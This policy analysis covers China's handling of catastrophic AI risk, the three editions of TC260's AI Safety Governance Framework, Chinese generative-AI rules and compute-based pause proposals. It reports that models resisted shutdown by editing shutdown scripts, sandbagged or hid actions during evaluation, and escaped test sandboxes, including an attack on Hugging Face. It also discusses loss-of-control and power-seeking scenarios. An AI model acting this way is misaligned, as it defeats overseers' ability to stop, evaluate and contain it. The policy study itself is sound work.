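# China's approach to catastrophic AI risk and the prospects for an international pause on frontier training

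## What a training pause would mean, and who speaks for China on AI

A pause on frontier AI training is a proposed agreement under which governments would halt the training of AI models above a stated size, either for a time or until certain conditions are met. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as those that write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks with little supervision. American and Chinese companies build most of them, so if either country stayed out of a pause, its developers would gain a lead. China's position is hard to read from outside because party leaders, regulators, state laboratories, professors and companies have all spoken about severe risks from AI, with very unequal authority. English translations also blur the terms they use.

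### Training runs and the case for limiting compute

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit, describes how developers build a model in stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, whenever the network makes mistakes. A large run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding correct answers in mathematics. Using the finished model is called inference. Some developers publish the weights of their models, which are then called open-weight models. Anyone can download, run and modify them, and nobody can recall them. Several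 leading Chinese companies release their models this way, so a halt to new runs would leave those copies in circulation.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip, rated at 312 trillion operations a second, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. The largest training runs have likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Bengio and colleagues. A run of that size would take roughly 530,000 A100s running for a week, or 26,500 running for twenty weeks. In practice it would take more chips or more time, because chips do not sustain their rated speed.

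Heim and Koessler's case for watching training compute is mostly practical. A developer can estimate it before a run starts, and a company that rents out chips can check it without learning trade secrets. Cutting compute to stay under a limit generally produces a weaker model, which makes evasion less useful. Transformer's commentary *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that the obvious alternatives, such as the number of users, the money spent and a model's demonstrated impact, track performance less closely, and that regulators can measure many of them only after release. Most people would like to limit capability itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a model treaty, says this would be preferable, but that nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it.

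Still, a pause would rely on compute more heavily than Heim and Koessler think is justified. They would use it as a first filter to identify which models regulators should examine, and they argue that compute alone should generally not determine what a developer must do afterwards. They do allow precautionary measures that regulators can later lift. By their reasoning, a compute ceiling is defensible as a temporary precaution but much harder to defend as a standing judgement that every model above it is dangerous.

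Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year, so a fixed ceiling would allow increasingly capable models unless the parties lowered it or restricted the research behind those gains. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, includes such research restrictions for this reason. A ceiling that covers only pre-training would also miss gains from post-training. In 2024 Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training compute, since fine-tuning usually added around 1% to the total. That advice is now dated, because Bengio and colleagues report that gains come increasingly from post-training. The draft treaty has a separate limit for it.

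A pause also raises the question of verification, or how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. The European Union applies extra duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and an American executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that both rules relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check.

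Advocates of a ceiling on training compute also disagree about where to set it, so two people who say they favour a pause may want very different things. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements, four of which would have states ban training runs above a set amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10²⁴ FLOP, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. The lowest limit is a hundredth of what the largest runs had used by late 2025, so it would force developers to scale back. The highest would let runs keep growing for about a year and a half at the recent rate of fivefold a year.

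### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large, possibly irreversible harm, such as mass casualties or humans losing control of AI. Three of the dangers that Bengio and colleagues assess fit this definition, though they do not define the term themselves.

The first is help with biological and chemical weapons. One cited study found that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build weapons. It is unclear how much this raises the real danger. An attacker still has to obtain materials and carry out difficult procedures. Laws and treaties also restrict realistic tests, so researchers often study harmless substitutes.

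The evidence is firmer for cyberattacks. In one competition an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, and criminals and state-linked groups already use such tools. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence stops before December 2025, knew of no attack that an AI system had carried out entirely by itself. Then, in July 2026, an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a set of essays on that month's World AI Conference in Shanghai, describes the attack.

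Loss of control means AI acting outside human direction in a way people cannot readily stop. Bengio and colleagues argue that the severe version requires a system able to undermine its overseers, a tendency to do so, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. They judged that systems in late 2025 lacked the necessary abilities. They also report wide disagreement among experts, some of whom think human extinction is possible while others find the whole scenario implausible. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement, adds to the concern because overseers would have less time to notice a problem.

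Chinese writers use the equivalent word, *shikong* (失控), more loosely, for anything from a misbehaving software agent to a threat to human survival. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) quotes an official framework on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The danger there is terrorists obtaining information, which an English-speaking specialist would classify as misuse. The frequency of *shikong* in Chinese documents is therefore a poor measure of how many of their writers fear rogue AI.

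### Pause, pacing, red line, ban

Four proposals often go under the name of "stopping AI", and a government can accept one and refuse the rest.

A pause halts training runs above a stated limit. Under the draft treaty, for example, states would forbid any run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference on existing models could continue, and *The Closing Window* says so explicitly about a regime based on the same plan.

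Pacing slows frontier development without stopping it. For example, governments might cap how much larger each year's biggest training run may be than the previous year's. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter on pacing called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to set the pace deliberately (Fortune, 2026), and asked the American government to support an international effort to build them. This request is more modest than the letter's title suggests, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text calls for neither a stop nor a pause.

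A red line is a capability or behaviour that developers or states agree never to allow, whatever the size of the model. In Beijing in March 2024, for example, a group of Chinese and Western scientists drew a red line against AI that can replicate or upgrade itself unless people explicitly approve and help. Developers could train models of any size if they could show that none crossed the line, but showing this is difficult.

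A ban on superintelligence would prohibit the development of AI vastly more capable than humans. The standard example is the statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, organised in October 2025. It calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). A ban and a pause can overlap in practice. The draft treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, but it does so mainly by limiting compute, because nobody can measure whether a model is superintelligent before it exists.

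### Anquan, and "development and security"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) can mean either "safety" or "security", so a text on AI *anquan* may concern accidents, attacks, the control of content, or all three. Translators must choose between the two English words, and sometimes use both in one sentence. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an article in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, says officials released an "AI Safety" framework during "Cybersecurity Awareness Week", although both Chinese names use *anquan*.

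The ambiguity matters most in the official formula that pairs "development and *anquan*". Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, the state gives equal weight to both. If *anquan* means "safety" here, the state is balancing economic growth against harmful failures of the technology; if it means "security", the state is balancing growth against threats to itself, which for the Communist Party include foreign hackers and politically dangerous speech. Chinese leaders apply the same pairing to food, energy and finance, so finding it in an AI document is weak evidence that anyone had loss of control in mind.

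The use of *anquan* may be shifting. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, Triolo says the term has more often referred to public safety and social stability, and he calls President Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety at the conference groundbreaking. At the same event, Graylin heard from contacts close to the regulators that the working definition is still security and information control, and that loss of control remains largely absent from company priorities. These accounts are compatible, since Triolo mainly describes what Xi and the safety institutes said, while Graylin mainly describes what regulators and companies do.

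### Who speaks for China

Xi Jinping and the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, set the direction that ministries turn into policy. The State Council, China's cabinet, runs the administration. The Foreign Ministry speaks for the state abroad, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China in July 2026 when 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, a Shanghai-based body concerned largely with training and computing capacity for developing countries.

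The central domestic institution is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which Sheehan and Singer call the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The industry and science ministries and the economic planning commission also have a role, mainly promoting the technology. Under the CAC's guidance, the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, writes AI safety standards and the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. Experts from companies such as Alibaba and Huawei help draft these documents.

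The bodies below these have expertise but little or no power to give orders. China has no single counterpart to Britain's AI Security Institute. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, researches policy and helps write standards. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, trains and tests large models. Triolo considers it perhaps the country's most capable evaluator of frontier systems, but finds little public evidence that it can legally demand access to a company's unreleased model. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance work on which risks deserve testing. Many of these organisations meet in the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that appeared in early 2025. Geopolitechs expected the new world organisation to replace it as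 China's main vehicle for AI safety, but CnAISDA was still active at the 2026 conference.

Chinese AI companies speak for themselves and may not know what the state intends. In July 2026 the heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that they felt no government pressure to stop publishing model weights. That month, Reuters and the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese authorities were considering export controls on advanced models.

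Articles in state media also differ in authority. An editorial in the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, usually reflects an agreed position, while a signed opinion piece in the *Global Times*, the paper's more combative tabloid, may reflect only its writer's views.

### Which documents carry weight

| Kind of text | Who issues it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders' speeches and Party decisions | Xi, the Central Committee | Highest political authority; no direct legal duty on companies |
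| Laws | National People's Congress and its Standing Committee | Binding |
| Administrative regulations | State Council | Binding, below laws |
| Departmental rules | CAC and ministries | Binding, below regulations |
| Mandatory national standards | State standards authorities | Binding technical requirements |
| Recommended standards | State standards authorities, often from TC260 drafts | Voluntary, though regulators may use them as a yardstick |
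| Frameworks and technical documents | TC260 and similar bodies | None |
| White papers, laboratory reports, scientists' statements | Think tanks, laboratories, universities | None |
| Interviews, articles and posts | Individuals | Personal opinion |

The table runs from most to least authoritative, and the top row is often the vaguest. A sentence from Xi can redirect a ministry without giving developers anything specific to do. Texts lower in the table can also gain authority. TC260 released the first version of its framework in 2024 and four months later published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. By October 2025, some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in effect. Sheehan and Singer expect China to move from guidance to binding requirements much faster than the United States does.

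Geopolitechs observes that Chinese academics debate AI governance intensely, but that many of their discussions seem to have limited influence on policy. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote that the 2025 framework had brought existential risks into policy considerations. This was his informed reading of a document with no legal force. Sheehan and Singer, who quote him, caution that such commentary is "not a perfect proxy" for what regulators will do. A headline reading "China recognises existential risk from AI" would misrepresent his reading as a commitment by the state.

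The same confusion can arise from careful work. Heim and Koessler mention "an early draft" of an AI law of the People's Republic of China that would use training compute to identify "critical AI". The draft was a proposal by a group of legal scholars, including Zhang Linghan of the China University of Political Science and Law, but a reader who does not follow the citation could take it for a government bill.

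## The AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024 to 2026

TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has published an edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework every September since 2024. Each edition lists AI risks, proposes technical countermeasures, and sets out what developers, regulators and users should do. The layout has changed little, which makes it easy to compare how the three editions treat a given risk. The treatment of loss of control has changed considerably. The 2024 edition treated it as speculation about the future and put it at the end of a list of ethical problems. By 2026 the framework described some of the same behaviour as a defect of existing models.

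### Version 1.0: a distant risk with no remedy of its own

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) sorts AI risks into two classes. Inherent risks come from flaws in the technology, such as biased algorithms or poisoned training data. Application risks come from its use, and the framework divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. Loss of control is the last entry, after discrimination and changes in traditional views of employment, fertility and education. The drafters warned of AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and ends up "attempting to seize control from humans". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes this a little more cautiously, as something the drafters could not rule out.

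The framework lists two countermeasures for the whole group of ethical risks, and they barely address this scenario. The first is that developers should filter training data and check outputs to prevent discrimination, which has no bearing on an AI that copies itself. The second is that AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and public safety should have efficient emergency controls. These might help, but only in those sectors, and only if the system had not already disabled them.

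The drafters were much more practical about weapons. They warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. They asked developers to keep sensitive material on those subjects out of training data, and to improve how they trace the end use of AI systems, so as to prevent uses such as making these weapons. Sheehan and Singer present the exclusion of such data as one of the countermeasures in the 2025 edition, but the 2024 edition already had the same wording.

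Another proposal in the 2024 framework is relevant to a training pause. The framework called for the state to register AI systems whose "computing and reasoning capacities" had passed a certain threshold, along with systems in particular industries. It gave no number for the threshold, and registering a system is much less restrictive than forbidding it. Still, Chinese policy circles are familiar with the idea of a rule that takes effect at a certain level of capability or computing power.

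Concordia AI, a safety and governance research group based in Beijing and Singapore, wrote at the time in its newsletter AI Safety in China that the framework gave "substantial treatment" to frontier risks. That description seems fair for the entries on weapons but somewhat overstated for loss of control.

### Version 2.0: a sudden leap, and a principle

The second edition came out on 15 September 2025. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains that it kept the overall structure but classified risks more finely and introduced new principles for grading them. The other main changes were the addition of a class of derivative risks, meaning wider consequences such as effects on employment and ethics, and a set of fundamental principles for trustworthy AI. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes these additions in China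 Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

They also made the loss-of-control scenario more specific. In the new description, AI might undergo a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before acquiring resources, copying itself and seeking power, according to The Straits Times. If capabilities rise gradually, a regulator can test each model and expect the next one to resemble it, but after a leap, tests on the previous model would give little warning.

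In the same edition, the drafters added a governance principle, "trusted application, preventing loss of control". The CAC later published an expert's commentary on its website, which said the principle was meant to guard against loss-of-control risks that threaten human survival and development, and described "AI breaking loose" as a possible scenario. This is among the plainest statements of existential risk on a Chinese government site. The CAC was evidently willing to be associated with the idea, but the commentary does not require anyone to act on it.

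This time the framework included measures specifically for loss of control. Sheehan and Singer report that an appendix on trustworthy AI begins with human control and calls for a system that leaves people the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations", the drafters suggested circuit breakers, which cut a system off automatically, and one-click controls. These switches are sensible protection against malfunctions, but weaker protection against the power-seeking AI in the drafters' own scenario, which would have a reason to interfere with them.

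According to Sheehan and Singer, this edition also contains the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the dangers of open-weight models. The drafters worried that defects in a published model would spread to everything built on it, and that criminals could more easily train malicious versions. They proposed stronger assessment of how security flaws spread, a countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

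Sheehan and Singer concluded that the framework's audience was mostly domestic, though some of its warnings could be diplomacy. If TC260 wrote mainly for foreign readers, the warnings would be poor evidence of what Chinese officials worry about at home. The first two editions both came with official English translations, and Hong Yanqing, the Beijing professor who had seen existential risk entering policy in the 2025 text, told China Daily that that text brought China closer to international norms. But TC260 released the framework during Cybersecurity Week, an event for Chinese officials and companies, although the United Nations General Assembly was meeting a week later. China used the UN meetings to present a different initiative, on spreading AI through the economy. The first edition had also led to Chinese standards, which a document written mainly for foreign readers would have been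 less likely to do.

### Version 3.0: the three classes

TC260 released the third edition on 14 September 2026, again at the opening of Cybersecurity Week. The drafting bodies included the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official release notice. Twenty-six research institutes, universities and companies took part, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean opinion column.

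The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes a year in which AI moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks. It says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, as models optimise and recursively improve themselves, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will outrun human foresight and control. The first edition, in 2024, said that a dangerous future could not be ruled out, whereas version 3.0 says that the process which might lead to one has started.

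The body of the document has three classes of risk.

| Class | Where the risk comes from | Examples | Pages on risks | Pages on countermeasures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data and computing facilities | Invented facts, poisoned data, models that deceive their testers | 3 | 2 |
| Application | Misuse, abuse and accidents in use | Agents that exceed their permissions, robots that injure people, automated cyberattacks | 6 | 3 |
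| Derivative | Effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics | Escape from human control | 2 | 1 |

The page counts are approximate and come from the table of contents of the Chinese text. The official English version labels the third class "secondary" risks in one heading and "derivative" risks in another, so news reports use both words for the same idea.

Escape from human control falls in the smallest class and gets far less space than faulty agents and cyberattacks. This understates the drafters' concern about losing control of AI, because they have moved several parts of the old scenario elsewhere. Under model flaws, in the inherent class, they now write that a model trying to complete a task may break rules, obtain system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may also deceive evaluators, hide its real abilities and refuse users'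 instructions. In 2024, the drafters described acquiring outside resources as something a future, self-aware AI might do. By 2026 they thought an ordinary model could do it without self-awareness, while pursuing an ordinary goal.

The same list has an entry on unreliable safety mechanisms that covers problems with both closed and open models. The safety rules of a closed model are opaque and hard for outsiders to audit. Users can remove or weaken the safeguards of an open model, and the developer cannot fix every copy. The criticism of open models is more uncomfortable for China because its leading companies publish their weights.

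### Models that resist shutdown or hide abilities

A box in the text gives the evidence for these worries, which the drafters credit to industry reports without naming any company or model. In the first kind of case, a model kept working after a user ordered it to shut down, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. In the second, a model recognised that it was being evaluated and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what it had done, to get a more favourable result. In the third, models trying to raise their test scores exploited flaws in the test environment, escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems.

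That last description fits the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports that on 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, had also called for particular vigilance about frontier models that bypass isolated test environments and attack real production systems. The framework's section on cyberattacks returns to the danger, with a scenario in which an agent given a legitimate task forms on its own the intention to attack and, in a severe case, causes a large incident without warning.

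The behaviour described in the box is awkward for Chinese policy, as the drafters partly acknowledge. They conclude that it challenges both people's ability to control and interrupt a system and the validity of safety evaluations. A model that performs badly on purpose can pass a test for dangerous abilities. Yet according to Sheehan and Singer, China's policy community hopes to use standards and model evaluations to manage AI without heavy regulation.

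Officials concede that the testing is incomplete even for simpler problems. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's support centre, said in CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026) that China still needed regular professional tests for contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. None of these tests would detect a model that was hiding its capabilities. The item, which state television produced to explain the new edition, focuses on grading, testing and the division of responsibility, and never mentions loss of control or catastrophic risk.

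### Two meanings of loss of control

The word *shikong* covers very different dangers in this edition. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing. It distinguishes two senses: a machine no longer operating according to its rules or its owner's wishes, and people losing the ability to steer and manage it.

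TC260 clearly uses *shikong* in the first sense when it describes a single robot going wrong in an automated warehouse and setting off a chain of accidents. The principle on preventing loss of control, which the CAC's expert had linked to human survival, now has "loss of control of agent behaviour" as its leading example. It ends with the aim of keeping AI under human control at all times, which fits either sense. So the principle has become more practical and, for someone worried about extinction, perhaps a little narrower.

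The Framework still addresses the wider concern, however. In its first principle, on inclusiveness and prudence, the Framework promises timely measures against risks to the public's legitimate rights, the public interest, national security, and the survival and development of humanity. The 2024 version of that principle covered only risks to the nation and its citizens.

### The grading and agent appendices

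Grading means sorting AI systems by how dangerous they are, so that stricter measures apply to the more dangerous ones. The AI Safety Governance Framework lists three grading factors: the setting in which a system is used, how intelligent it is, and how widely it is used. The 2025 edition already had these factors, and the new appendix has five levels, with more detailed rules for each industry to follow, according to OhmyNews.

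The scheme is reasonable for deployed products, since a chatbot that recommends films needs less scrutiny than an equally capable system that controls a power grid. The scheme fits frontier training less well, because two of its three dimensions describe use, and a model in training has no users yet. Training compute is not one of the dimensions. Even the most capable model in the world could have little to be graded on until its developer released it, and by then the risks that a training pause addresses would already exist.

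The drafters also ask developers to check safety during training, as the technology analyst Poe Zhao points out in The Indian Express' *Why China’s answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America’s*. But the framework gives no independent evaluator an enforceable right to stay inside a laboratory and watch the training, which some American executives proposed in 2026.

The appendix on agents is about nine pages long in Chinese, three times the space given to derivative risks and their countermeasures combined. OhmyNews compares its method to personnel management. Each agent gets its own identity, as an employee would, and only the permissions its job requires. A human must approve high-risk operations. When retiring an agent, the operator withdraws its credentials and ends any processes still running. China had already issued a standard on agent identity, and the appendix extends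 the idea to an agent's entire lifecycle.

These measures would make a misbehaving agent easier to find and limit the damage it could do, whatever caused the misbehaviour. But they assume the agent stays within its permissions, and the models described in the box on shutdown did not. Limited permissions and human approval are worth having against a model with today's abilities, though they would need separate testing against one that looks for ways around them, and models can distort this kind of testing.

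The framework also includes a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting in which companies can try new products under relaxed rules. OhmyNews reports that the sandbox has entry standards for each field and conditions under which a company is exempt from liability. An official from the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies told state television, in the item that CNR republished, that it gives innovators room to make mistakes and correct them. The sandbox is part of the framework's promotional side, which the drafters never present as conflicting with its protective side.

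### Innovation as "first priority"

TC260 begins the framework's principles by making the promotion of innovative AI development the "first priority" (第一要务). Sceptics would quote this line because, read alone, it seems to rule out a government halt to training.

The sentence that puts AI innovation first also gives development and *anquan* equal weight, and makes preventing AI risks the drafters' starting point and ultimate goal. Taken literally, these three statements cannot all be true. They are formulaic, and all three were in the 2024 edition, where the official English has "prioritize the innovative development of AI". Chinese officials who favour restraint and those who favour speed can each cite the part they like. The phrase about innovation does show that the drafters work within a policy of expansion, but it cannot show how they would choose if innovation and safety clearly conflicted,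 because they wrote the sentence partly to avoid that choice.

The 2026 sentence adds a clause, absent in 2024, that calls for active study of consensus norms for dealing with catastrophic AI risks. This is the part of the framework closest to the subject of an international pause, but it commits nobody to a result and names no norm, deadline or forum. A later principle does give the new World AI Cooperation Organization a role in international cooperation generally. Norms set by consensus would also give every major country, including China, a say. China probably would not have added the clause if it wanted to avoid discussing the subject, but the weak wording suggests it has not decided on limits.

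### Export controls as an AI safety risk

The framework lists supply chain risk among the inherent risks of AI, alongside faulty chips and insecure software components. It says that certain countries use technological monopolies and unilateral measures such as export controls to create barriers to development and maliciously cut off the global AI supply chain, which creates a risk of losing access to chips, software, tools and services. This evidently refers to the United States, which restricts sales of advanced chips to China. The first edition had the same entry, without the word "services".

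This belongs in the framework because *anquan* means security as well as safety, though to an English-speaking reader it looks like a misplaced trade complaint. If a hospital's AI system fails because a foreign supplier withdrew, that is a security failure in the Chinese sense, even though the model did not cause it. The objection does not extend to export controls in general, since the 2024 edition tells Chinese providers to comply with export control requirements when they supply models and algorithms abroad.

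An OhmyNews columnist considers the entry the most remarkable in the document because it shows the two governments starting talks with different definitions of the threat. As the columnist reads it, Americans fear technology escaping human control, while China fears it escaping the order of state and society, partly because of American controls. This contrast is too simple, since the drafters also describe models deceiving their testers, but the point about negotiations is sound. Chips are the easiest part of frontier training to restrict, and an American proposal to slow training by withholding them would match the drafters' description of an AI risk. According to OhmyNews, the appendix on trustworthy AI, which began with human control in 2025, now also includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to take sides.

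The section on cyberattacks reflects a similar rivalry, adding that uneven development of AI upsets the balance of security in cyberspace. The Straits Times reports that the day before the release, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. A Chinese official who is very worried about frontier AI may therefore be worried mainly about other countries' models.

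### How far the framework shows priorities

The framework is not binding, so its drafters did not have to decide what to give up for safety. They could also list a risk without committing anyone to act on it, so the length of the list is a poor guide to priorities. Sheehan and Singer counted nearly thirty risks in the 2025 edition and considered it an open question how the Party ranks them. They noted that the main driver of binding rules had been control of politically sensitive content, and judged that China gives more weight to development than to risk, in both rhetoric and practice.

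In late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, published a broad report on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, the report acknowledged that artificial general intelligence could escape human control, but ranked this as a medium-to-low governance priority because the think tank considered it unlikely in the near term. The think tank also tested coding models and found that most lacked adequate safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Its staff were evidently concerned about AI risks, but expected misuse to come before loss of control.

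The ranking is better evidence of priorities than the framework, because a ranking has to place some risks below others. But the reported reason concerns likelihood, and someone who accepted the estimate could still rank the risk higher because of its severity. The report also came before the attack on Hugging Face and before version 3.0 described self-improvement as under way. A judgement that the danger is not coming soon should change as evidence to the contrary arrives, which makes it less of an obstacle to a pause than a settled belief that the danger is imaginary. For now, though, the usual official case for safety is still economic. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) argues in its preface that industry will grow sustainably only if it builds a "safety core" into the "flywheel" of development.

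Work on formal standards followed the first two editions of the framework, which its defenders can cite as evidence that it is more than words. The labelling standards came after the first edition. Ten days after the second, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on grading risks, Sheehan and Singer report. Wen told China Central Television, in an interview excerpted by China Daily, that the third edition is not mandatory but is a benchmark that regulators may follow when they oversee AI products. Chinese authorities have also begun drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety, the subject the framework's drafters covered at greatest length in 2026.

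The record is more mixed for catastrophic risk. On 22 September 2025, a week after the second edition, TC260 issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies. These would be a natural place for the new principle on loss of control, but according to AI Safety in China, they do not explicitly address frontier risks. The framework does preview later standards, but some of its warnings become standards much sooner than others. Standards on labelling came quickly, and work on standards for agents is now under way. There is not yet a standard on escape from human control in the strong sense, which may be partly because nobody has a reliable test to write into one.

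The other reply is that Xi Jinping has raised similar concerns himself. In July 2026 he attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai for the first time, as AI Safety in China noted. He told the authorities to pay close attention to both the intrinsic and the derivative risks of AI, and said that AI should "always remain under human control", The Straits Times reports. He repeated the point about control in Washington that September, according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026). The two kinds of risk he named are the first and third classes in TC260's scheme, so he has picked up the experts' vocabulary, or his speechwriters and TC260 draw on the same sources. Either way, officials who raise loss of control no longer have to fear that the subject sounds foreign or eccentric. The day after TC260 released version 3.0, the foreign ministry's spokesman cited it to reporters as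 evidence that China takes AI risks seriously, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

Xi did not specify what keeping AI under human control would require, which could mean a switch on every agent, a licence for every large model or a limit on training. Brian Tse, who founded Concordia AI, said in CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over how to frame and prioritise them. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, an interview from before the third edition, thought the government had raised AI safety as an issue but had not settled its position. The 2026 framework fits that description well. Its diagnosis is stronger than before, but it asks for further study of catastrophic risk instead of proposing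 a remedy. Sheehan and Singer note that the Party has its own reason to take the question seriously, since an AI beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control.

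## Chinese rules that bind AI developers

The AI Safety Governance Framework has no legal force. China's binding AI rules mostly apply when a company offers an AI service to the public, and none of those covered here expressly lets an official order a company to stop training an unreleased model. But one newer rule requires companies to review their own research before it starts, and the state can also pressure companies in ways that no AI rule mentions.

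### What a developer must do before a public launch

The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and six other central government departments issued in July 2023. They took effect on 15 August and, as departmental rules, bind companies. They cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, including through an API.

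Article 7 requires a company preparing to launch a chatbot to use training data and base models from lawful sources, respect intellectual property, obtain consent for personal information, and take steps to make the data more accurate and diverse. If people label the data by hand, the company needs clear labelling rules and spot checks. It must also keep the chatbot's output within the law, which prohibits incitement to subversion or separatism, discrimination and false information, among other things. This list restricts what a model may say but doesn't cover dangerous abilities such as helping someone build a weapon.

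Article 17 also requires companies whose services have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator under earlier rules on recommendation algorithms. The measures do not define the quoted phrase, but it would easily fit a popular chatbot. Xie Shipo and Zhao Pan (2023), of the law firm Han Kun, call these the core regulatory requirements for generative AI. Since November 2025, a recommended national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), has set out basic safety requirements for generative AI services.

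On paper this is a filing system, and the measures contain no explicit requirement for a regulator to approve the launch. But The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes the industry as working under a licensing regime. Distributors can also enforce the rules. Xie and Zhao report that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT services on 31 July 2023, two weeks before the measures took effect. The store told the developers that they lacked permits required under existing rules on synthetic media.

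After launch, a company that finds illegal content must stop generating it, correct the model (for example, by further training) and report to the authorities. It must also explain its training data, labelling rules and algorithms to inspectors who ask. Penalties come from other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases suspend the service. PwC China (2023) notes that the final version dropped the April 2023 draft's provisions for fines and permanent termination of a service. Those penalties would not have applied to a model still in training.

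### The exemption for research

Article 2 of the measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI but "have not provided generative AI services to the (mainland) public". The official Chinese text contains the same exemption. A company can therefore train a model of any size, test it and use it internally without filing anything under these rules.

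The article on training data mentions pre-training, but it applies to "providers", whom the measures define as those who use the technology to offer services. Once a chatbot is public, regulators can ask how the company trained it, which gives companies a reason to train lawfully from the start. Regulators could not easily use the article to stop a training run whose results stay in the laboratory.

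The text is less clear about a company that runs a public chatbot while training its successor, as large developers normally do. Such a company is already a provider, so the rules may apply to the successor to some extent. But inspections under Article 19 concern services, so the wording favours the company.

 A regulator able to suspend the existing chatbot may not need to win that argument.

Chinese specialists read the rules in much the same way. AI Safety in China summarises an article in *Science* whose authors include Zhang Linghan, the legal scholar behind one of the draft AI laws, and staff of Alibaba and DeepSeek. They argue that Chinese regulation helps innovation by focusing on service providers and exempting scientific research and the open-sourcing of models. They also suggest more caution with frontier models, because misuse of open-source ones could pose "extreme risks".

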